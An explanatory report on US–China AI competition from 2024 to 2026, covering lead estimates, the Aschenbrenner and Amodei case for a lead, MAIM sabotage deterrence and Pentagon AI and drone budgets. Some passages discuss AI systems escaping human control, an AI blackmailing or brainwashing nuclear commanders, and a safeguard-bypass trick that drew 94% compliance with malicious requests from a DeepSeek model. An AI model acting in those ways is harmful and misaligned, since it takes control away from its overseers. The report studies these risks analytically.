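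If Chan is right, reaching AGI first is not the Chinese government's main aim, so it is not racing in the sense that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use. A race dynamic can still exist, since American controls pushed China to speed up its work on chips. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Chan, agreed that calling it a "race" was too simple. But he thought the idea had more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where politicians more often used it to justify decisions they had already made.

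The dispute matters most for the argument that China will build AGI first if the United States slows down. That argument is weaker if Beijing is not trying to build AGI. If Beijing concentrated its scarce chips in one or two labs and told them to reach AGI, that would be strong evidence against Chan's view.

The difference in goals matters less for ordinary military competition. An army that puts adequate models into thousands of drones and command posts could gain more than an army that barely uses its country's better model. Probasco and colleagues warn that the American lead in frontier models does not guarantee a lead in military AI.

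### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

In April 2025 a House committee put the American lead over China in AI at about three months and rejected the common estimate of 18 months, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A year later Chan estimated the lead at "several months or more". In June 2026 Edelman said it could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asked. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese but were still some months behind the strongest American models.

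Analysts can agree on test scores but still reach different estimates of how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI. One measure of the lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. If the top American score rises by 12 points a year and the best Chinese model is 6 points behind, the lag is six months. If the American score had risen twice as fast, the same 6-point gap would be a lag of three months.

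The choice of test also matters, since a model can be close to the frontier in one skill and well behind in another. Most comparisons use released models, which leaves out any stronger ones that labs have not made public.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should consider what Chinese AI systems can do, not only how far behind they are. It found that these systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. A lag of several months offers little protection from a model that is already good enough for a particular attack. The lag would matter more if the first country to reach some higher level of AI gained a decisive strategic advantage.

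### How American policy looks from Beijing

Chinese officials usually describe American policy as an attempt to hold China back. When the United States announced its chip controls in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused the US of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. American officials have made this view easy to believe, because Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead and the Trump administration openly sought global dominance.

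Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected Chinese research "to some degree", but that China was determined to close the gap.

Edelman wonders whether the American controls also strengthened the nationalists in Beijing who wanted China to make everything itself, and so became a self-fulfilling prophecy. He concedes that nobody may ever know.

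A Chinese planner can regard the PLA's interest in finding submarines as defence against a powerful foreign navy that operates near China's coast, but an American planner can see it as a threat to one of the main obstacles to an invasion of Taiwan. Both sides can also sincerely believe that they are catching up. American officials said they needed thousands of autonomous drones to counter China's larger numbers, while the PLA wants AI to offset American strengths at sea and in space.

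AI could also make a crisis harder to control. Edelman gives the example of an air-defence system containing some AI that shoots down an aircraft, where neither government can explain what happened before the other has to respond. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA is interested in software that interprets world events and suggests responses. If Chinese leaders come to rely on it, they could receive an American warning along with the software's interpretation, which might be wrong.

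## The argument over seeking a decisive lead, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, American analysts disagreed about how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Some wanted it to get far ahead of China. Others wanted states to threaten to sabotage any project that might let one of them dominate the rest, and still others wanted the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence.

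### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued from four premises:

1. Superintelligence will give its owner complete military dominance over states without it. A lead of a year or two would be enough, and a lead of months might be.
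2. China can compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American methods.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.
4. A treaty would not last, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it.

He concluded that the United States and its allies must stay well ahead, ideally by about two years. They could then use part of that lead to slow down and make their systems safe. Once they were clearly winning, they would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

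Aschenbrenner's evidence for the first premise was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expected superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's advantage did.

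He defended the fourth premise by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months of AI progress could be decisive, a secret crash programme would be far more tempting.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). An "entente" of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' strong position after the Cold War. The US-China Commission, which made its Manhattan Project proposal the following month, treated "racing to and acquiring" AGI as the goal, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted to use a lead to obtain a settlement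 with other countries.

Anthropic made a more limited case in *2028* (2026). It described a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI rather than a race with a finish line. It argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese labs' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres and prevented them from training on American models' answers. It expected that in a close contest, companies in both countries would release models without prudent checks and governments would put off regulation.

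Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs were less careful, but they do not show that a close race made anyone less careful.

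### Would a lead be decisive?

The political scientist James Fearon disputes Aschenbrenner's first premise in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon doubts that AI could change this. If a superintelligence built a near-perfect missile shield, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities. Its generals could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, so the attacker's AI could not predict their choice. A first strike would also have to work on the first try, without a realistic test beforehand.

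If a state has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 87%. Even if the attacker's chance is 99.9% per weapon, the chance that at least one survives is 18%, and few leaders would accept such odds of losing a city.

This calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. A cyberattack that disabled the entire command system would break that assumption, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make discoveries of this kind. He suggests that sensors could find quiet submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage launchers, and some new technology might switch off every weapon remotely. Fearon proposes protecting command systems from cyberattacks by cutting them off from outside networks, but admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who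 run them.

Other critics doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI systems may soon do AI research by themselves. Progress could then be so fast that a lead of a few months would mean a huge difference in capability.

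Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that a state could safely attack a nuclear power soon after building superintelligence. It is weaker over longer periods, because the leading state would have more time to invent and build new defences. Even if he is right, political leaders could believe otherwise. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, warns in the same collection that a state might attack to prevent an advantage that its rival could never have gained. The missile gap shows that governments can misjudge a rival this badly.

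### Spending a six-month lead

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both hope that a lead would leave more time for safety work. Suppose a lab is six months ahead, meaning that its closest rival would need six months at its present pace to match the lab's best model. The lab could stop improving that model for three months and work only on safety.

| What happens | Lead after the pause |
|---|---|
| The rival keeps its present pace | 3 months |
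| The rival works 50% faster | 1.5 months |
| The rival doubles its pace | None |
| The lead was really only four months | 1 month |
| The rival steals the model on the first day | The rival is 3 months ahead |

A sensible lab would pause only if it could rule out the worst of these outcomes. It would need to meet several conditions:

- **It knows roughly how large its lead is.** Labs can test their rivals' released models, but not the ones their rivals keep secret.
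- **It is ahead of every important rival.** A lab six months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American lab. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, writes in the 2025 collection that companies' decisions now shift the competitive balance within weeks or months.
- **It can protect its model and methods.** In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could easily infiltrate American labs. A thief with a copy of an AI that does AI research could use it to overtake a more cautious owner.
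- **The rival cannot speed up much.** News of the pause might persuade a rival government to give its labs more money and chips.
- **Three months is long enough to make the model safer.** Aschenbrenner's own example of a useful delay is six months, which would use up the whole lead.
- **A three-month lead is still enough.** If the lab or its government thinks that a few months could decide who dominates the world, it will want to keep all six.

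The last condition is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because the more decisive he thinks a short lead is, the less reason he has to expect anyone to give one up.

The lab would also have to choose when to pause. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a leading company that uses a lead of two to nine months to prepare AI systems to take over safety research. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* suggests that such a company should generally wait until its AI is just capable enough to take over this research, even though waiting carries some risk of losing control. Pausing earlier would use up time the company needs later. A company with a large lead could pause at both points, but a company acting alone is unlikely to have such a lead.

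Labs can use a lead without stopping development. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Limiting a release gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. It may reduce the lab's sales, but the lab can keep developing its next model. A limited release is therefore only weak evidence that a lab would stop development, which would use up its lead.

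Supporters of a lead can reply that six months is too short and that their policies would produce a longer one. With an 18-month lead, a lab that paused for three months would still be 12 months ahead even if its rival doubled its pace in that time. But controls on China would not widen the gap between American labs. Those labs would need their own rules or agreement before one could pause without losing ground to another.

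### Talks from a position of strength

Anthropic supports discussing safety with Chinese experts and thinks the talks would go best if the United States had a large lead. It expects a lead to increase American influence over how China handles safety. Aschenbrenner similarly thinks China will accept a deal once it knows it cannot win.

A state that expects to lose could also try to stop the leader before its lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger and hopes an early offer would prevent last-ditch sabotage. The offer would be hard to trust, because the United States could break its promises once it was dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would find little comfort in American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

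Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation system as a precedent, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main treaty in 1968, when both had large arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from building their own. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

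One case cannot settle the question, and a trailing state has good reason to accept limits that also bind the leader. The leader may be harder to persuade because it gives up more. If the contest has no end, as Anthropic describes it, persuading the United States would be harder still, because it would always have a reason to extend its lead before negotiating.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed another strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, it works as follows:

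1. A state that builds and controls a superintelligence could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, the AI could endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop it in either case.
2. The rivals can find the project, because frontier AI needs huge data centres and most labs have poor security.
3. They warn the state about what they will not accept, such as a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without people.
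4. If the state continues, they begin with limited sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run. They can move on to larger cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.
5. Because the state expects this response, it chooses a slower or less threatening path. Each side then has a reason to accept inspections, which make unexpected attacks less likely.

States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these targets could have retaliated as heavily as China or the United States could, so the cases provide little evidence of how a great power would respond.

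In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would change a determined state's behaviour. The state loses its project if it stops, and loses much the same thing if it continues and its rivals destroy the project. Suppose stopping is worth 0, winning is worth 100, the project costs 5 and sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding. Continuing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, so the state continues. If successful sabotage also brought a further loss of 6, continuing would be worth 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4 on average, and the state would stop.

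The threat of a wider war could easily supply that further loss, but it also makes the strategy dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even if it did not stop a determined state. Limited attacks would show how seriously the state's rivals took the danger, and defending against the attacks would use money the state could have spent on research.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's AI progress reliably. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. Even if rivals found the project, they might not know how dangerous its AI was. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that data centres are hard to hide because they use billions of dollars of equipment and give off a lot of heat. Their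 reply answers the objection about finding a project better than the one about judging its capabilities.

Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the plan needs a point at which rivals can detect the danger and still stop it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, its author worries that AI systems designing their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this process to take months or years, and they suggest setting earlier red lines as inspections improve. They also argue that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead to a nuclear response, but nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

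Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that attacking American data centres is too risky. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also fear that two governments watching for an unclear danger would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

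Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence itself, and that warnings and inspections would reduce them. This is persuasive if rivals would attack even without MAIM, but less so if most governments would otherwise treat training an AI as normal business, as Wildeford and Delaney say they do now. In that case, MAIM would lead governments to see training as a reason for war.

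Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they spread out and protect their data centres so that neither could expect an attack to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

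These proposals conflict with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to leave their projects open to sabotage. Pursuing a lead creates a similar conflict, because a lab protecting its lead has to secure its computers against theft, which also makes secret sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to every other kind of sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks.

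### Can racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises used by people who favour racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both premises should not want to race.

If China believed that an American project would end its ability to defend itself, it would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A limited attack on data centres might seem less dangerous than permanent defeat. China might instead steal the technology, as Soviet spies did during the Manhattan Project, but then the United States would lose its lead. If better security made theft harder, China would be more tempted to attack.

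The United States could avoid both outcomes in three situations. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have little reason to race it. The United States might keep its project secret, but the energy, chips and staff involved would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win and see no need to attack, but then the race would be so close that nobody could safely slow down. This is a serious problem for people who want a large lead so they can use it for safety work, since the lead could provoke an attack.

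Katzke and Futerman also think the first premise implies that losing control would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army would be dangerous to its owner if it stopped obeying. A decisive lead would probably require a very rapid jump in capability, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. If people did keep control, the few who ran the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans, so the project could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

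Someone who thinks AI will bring large advantages gradually, as Anthropic's description of a continuing contest suggests, can reject the premises of Katzke and Futerman's argument. They accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But if superintelligence would not be decisive, the case for reaching it first whatever the consequences also fails. The argument for seeking a lead is strongest when the lead would be large enough to be useful but too small to make a rival desperate. Neither side has shown how governments could tell whether a lead falls within that range.

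A supporter of racing can also accept the premises but think the danger of losing control is small. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate that danger, though their example uses a 10% risk. If the risk were 1%, inspections would have to reduce the chance of a rival secretly winning to below 1% before restraint made sense. The disagreement about treaties is therefore partly about how dangerous the technology is.

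Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, doubts that slowing down would make conflict less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities. Faster, more open development, she argues, could shorten that period. Brundage replies in effect that speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which is hardest to get from competitors who each believe a secret could be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

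Katzke and Futerman base their hopes for a treaty partly on earlier work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology without revealing too many other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think ordinary AI fails both tests but a superintelligence project would pass them, because its data centres would stand out and it would not yet be part of the economy. In their own essay in the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected. Their conclusion fits better if labs reach superintelligence by gradually improving the models they sell, since inspectors would then have to examine the same data centres that serve businesses and armed forces.

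## How much military money there is and where it goes, 2025 to 2026

Private companies pay for nearly all the data centres that train frontier models. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for military AI computing and even more for drones. By December the bills in Congress would have provided a small part of the drone money and, at most, a minor part of the computing money.

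### What the administration asked for

The budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, was $1.5 trillion. About $1.45 trillion of it was for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, and most of the rest was for nuclear weapons work elsewhere in the government. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says the money will ensure "military dominance for decades to come".

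The table uses figures from that document, from DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) and from the trade publication MeriTalk. Some rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Mandatory part of the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All national defence | about $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $350 billion |
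| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion (requested) | $54 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Defence against drones | $3.1 billion (requested) | $20.6 billion | at least $14.4 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million (received) | $54.6 billion | $53.6 billion |
| AI and joint command | – | $58.5 billion | at least $46 billion |
| "Sovereign AI arsenal", within the row above | new programme | $46 billion | $46 billion |

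The mandatory funding in the last column is one-off money that Congress would provide through a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

### Drones

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in 2025 to test drones and the software that coordinates them. It took over from Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. DAWG's budget request was about 240 times what it received the year before.

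That comparison exaggerates the growth in drone spending, because officials put a whole package called Drone Dominance under the group's name. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the package's $53.6 billion into five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on land and at sea
- $14.4 billion to defend more than 250 sites against enemy drones
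- $13.5 billion for logistics in contested areas
- $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, which lets machines work together
- $4.3 billion for the people, exercises and upkeep needed to use the machines

A fairer comparison includes all autonomous systems and all defences against drones. The total for these rose from $16.5 billion in the 2026 request to about $74.6 billion, four and a half times as much. Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is mainly for making machines act more intelligently, though some of the equipment would also contain AI.

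Officials justified the drone money mostly by pointing to current wars. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG, cited Ukraine and the war with Iran. In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), he complained that an enemy could attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. China was a reason for Replicator and probably still is for its successor. But a cheap attack drone does not need a frontier model, so a large drone budget is weak evidence about whether a government is racing towards AGI.

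### Computing power and frontier models

Journalists reported three figures for the Pentagon's planned spending on AI computing: $46 billion, nearly $30 billion and $4.2 billion. The $46 billion appears to be a total that includes the other two amounts.

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan to build protected data centres for highly classified work and fill them with AI chips and supercomputers. In a procurement table, the Department of War (2026) requests $30.5 billion of mandatory money for the defence secretary's office. That sum matches the plan plus $1 billion for a new investment fund. A separate $4.2 billion procurement line is called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. According to the news site Defence Blog, it had no funding in earlier years and no regular money in 2027.

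These two parts total $33.7 billion of the $46 billion, leaving $12.3 billion. The remainder appears to be in the mandatory money for department-wide operating costs. Subtracting every other purpose listed for that money in the Pentagon's mandatory budget tables also leaves $12.3 billion. Operating money usually pays for services and upkeep, so this part may include rented computing power. The Pentagon said some of the $46 billion would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

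The main aim, however, was for the government to own its computers. The Pentagon described its existing AI chips as scattered clusters that different offices had bought as they needed them. It wanted large shared computing centres, regional centres near its military commands and small ones in containers for use in the field. The plan includes a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon might train its own models, but officials did not publish the core's size.

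Chipmakers and builders would receive much of this money. The labs would benefit mainly if the Pentagon ran their models on the new machines. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists $6.8 billion of the $58.5 billion for applying in-house and commercial AI. A further $500 million was for projects to automate work such as cyber operations, intelligence reports and equipment maintenance. Both sums are for using AI, not for training the next frontier model.

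### A bet on one-off money

Mandatory funding made up 24% of the Pentagon's 2027 request. In the 2026 request it was 12%, or $113.3 billion of $961.6 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025). New AI and drone programmes depended on mandatory funding far more than the Pentagon as a whole did.

Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, explained why in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The Pentagon would have longer to spend mandatory money, which suited fast-changing technologies. Mandatory money also suited programmes that needed a large one-time increase. This was risky from the start, because congressional elections were coming in November and the prospects for another reconciliation bill were already poor.

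The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee criticized this approach in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It said that using one-time money for multiyear contracts was "at best, a contradiction in terms". When Congress misses its funding deadline, it usually passes a temporary measure that continues regular funding but not reconciliation money. The committee also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. At that pace, even a fully funded AI arsenal would have led to only about $23 billion of firm orders in its first year.

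### What Congress did

A reconciliation bill would have been in addition to the yearly authorisation and appropriations bills. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its version of the authorisation bill in early June.

A few days later, the House Appropriations Committee published its *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), worth $1.072 trillion. The bill includes the $1 billion in regular money that the administration had requested for DAWG, $1.4 billion for a task force on defence against drones, and $1.1 billion for the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology.

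The same week, senators on the appropriations committee cast doubt on a second reconciliation bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, then said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026). A willingness to cut other weapons is better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than a request for extra money.

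In November the Senate committee tried to save some programmes by moving nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into its regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for new munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and an extra $3 billion for DAWG. These appear to account for almost $59 billion of the $69 billion. Even if the committee had put all the rest into AI computing, that would have covered less than a quarter of the $46 billion.

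House and Senate negotiators published a compromise authorisation bill on 8 December. Carter (2026) reported in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* that the bill approved $1.15 trillion and left out the $350 billion of mandatory funding. The omission did not itself take money from any programme, because authorisation bills don't provide money. But no other bill then moving through Congress would have supplied the full amount.

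### What the missing money means

DAWG would get about $4 billion if the Senate committee's $3 billion were added to the $1 billion request. That is 7% of what the administration wanted but almost 18 times what the group received in 2026. With only the $1 billion in the House bill, it would still get more than four times its 2026 amount. Marks feared that the group would lose momentum. He seemed especially worried about his effort to standardise equipment, after soldiers in Alabama told him they were using six to eight different drone systems in one exercise, each requiring different skills.

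Funding for the AI arsenal is less secure because the administration requested all $46 billion of it as mandatory money. Without that money, at most $12.5 billion of the $58.5 billion request for AI and joint command would remain. The Pentagon can still rent commercial computing power and use commercial models, so the shortfall may leave it more dependent on technology companies than it wanted to be.

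A planned command for autonomous warfare has a similar problem. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) argued that a permanent command would give contractors a lasting source of demand. But *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that its startup money was to come from the reconciliation bill.

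Congress's decisions also affect whether American spending fits Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires military budgets to grow by more than 10% a year after inflation. The Pentagon described its request as an increase of about 42%, which would far exceed that threshold and implies a 2026 total of roughly $1.06 trillion. Without the mandatory money, the increase is about 9% before inflation, which is faster than normal but below the threshold. Some of the growth comes from the war with Iran and low stocks of munitions, and has little to do with AI.

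### The comparison with private money

The labs' agreements with the Pentagon are tiny compared with the sums in the request. The four agreements of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each, or $0.8 billion in total. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. The $0.8 billion total equals 0.7% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in that quarter.

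| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ceilings of the four Pentagon agreements with labs | $0.8 billion |
| Proposed AI arsenal, over several years | $46 billion |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, one quarter of 2026 | about $108 billion |
| Investment by large American technology companies, 2025 | over $300 billion |
| Planned investment by four American technology companies, 2026 | $650 billion |

At the 2026 rate, those four companies invest $0.8 billion about every 11 hours and $46 billion in less than four weeks.

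Defence contracts are also small compared with what the labs earn from other customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue for 2025 was more than $20 billion, and Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. A $200 million contract ceiling is about 1% of either figure, and the Pentagon may spread the payments over several years. Anthropic may have lost as much revenue when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies as its Pentagon agreement could bring in.

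Technology companies with large cloud businesses have increased their sales to the armed forces. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with such companies between 2018 and 2022, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House (Bego, 2026). Even if the Pentagon paid the full amount, that averages about $10.6 billion a year, less than 4% of what the large technology companies invested in 2025.

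The size of military demand therefore does not set the pace of frontier AI. A lab that lost every defence customer would still have a strong commercial reason to train its next model. DARPA had far more influence over AI research in the 1980s because there was much less private money.

### Europe and defence start-ups

World military spending reached $2.72 trillion in 2024, up 9.4% from 2023 after inflation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The total covers everything from pensions to submarines and does not show how much governments spent on AI. The increase began before the administration's 2027 request and extends well beyond the United States and China.

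European Union countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. Bego reports that venture capital for European companies whose AI has both civilian and military uses grew by around 80% in a year. Five new European funds specialising in defence technology opened in 2025, bringing the total to 13. European investment started from a low base, though, and American defence technology still attracts about three times as much investment as defence technology in all the European NATO countries combined.

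Government demand can decide whether a defence start-up survives. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for all of 2024. Investors were largely betting on future government orders. Germany's Helsing and Portugal's Tekever now work mainly on military AI, and they have no consumer product like ChatGPT to bring in revenue if those orders do not arrive.

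Bego expects military spending to help smaller countries build AI industries. South Korea has drawn its large technology companies into military production, and Ukraine and Israel have used battlefield experience to develop products they can export. These countries mostly compete to apply AI well. Their spending could add competitors in military AI but not in the race to build frontier models, which takes far more capital.

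### Influence beyond the size of the contracts

Defence money could still influence the labs more than the totals suggest. Guaranteed demand is the weakest explanation of how it might do so, because commercial customers already buy so much and the 2027 budget has shown how unreliable military demand can be. The Senate committee told the Pentagon that the surest way to show industry consistent demand was "consistent budgeting".

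Access to classified work may be more valuable. A lab that runs its model on secret networks can learn what military users need, and its product becomes harder to replace as staff build their work around it. But in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure service for its three million staff that came to include models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This makes it easier for staff to switch between models, which limits what any one lab gains.

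The value of political favour is harder to estimate. A lab may accept a small contract to keep the goodwill of a government that also regulates its much larger commercial business. Bego cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a warning that closeness to the government can also put a company at risk.

The strongest argument that defence money matters is that it could support frontier AI through a downturn. Investors increasingly doubt that frontier AI will earn back what companies are spending on it. Bego suggests that governments might sustain this spending for strategic reasons, and that AI companies are already seeking government contracts and support. Without such help, companies might turn to cheaper, open models, which would suit China and smaller countries better. That gives Washington a reason to help if it wants to stay ahead.

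Direct military purchases could not make up for a large cut in technology companies' spending. If the four companies cut their planned $650 billion by a quarter, they would spend $162.5 billion less. All the money for the AI arsenal would cover 28% of that cut, and it could be spent only once.

Loans could provide much more money. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that make critical technologies, and Congress has to set aside only part of each loan's value to cover possible losses. The administration requested $20 billion to cover such losses, to be used with existing authority to lend up to $200 billion. That much lending could support a good deal of chipmaking and other AI supply in a crisis, though the office's mission is to finance industry rather than cover a lab's running costs. But the $20 billion was also part of the mandatory request. The House bill gives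 the office $216 million, which would support $2.16 billion in loans.

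## The conflict over who limits military use of AI models, 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to buy AI only from companies that would let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop two limits on how its models could be used. By September the armed forces had moved about 90% of their classified AI work to Anthropic's rivals, and two federal courts had reached opposite results on whether the government could declare the company a security risk.

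### The January strategy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a new AI strategy on 9 January. It was the Pentagon's third such plan in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) called for "Military AI Dominance" and an "AI-first" force, and Hegseth claimed that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

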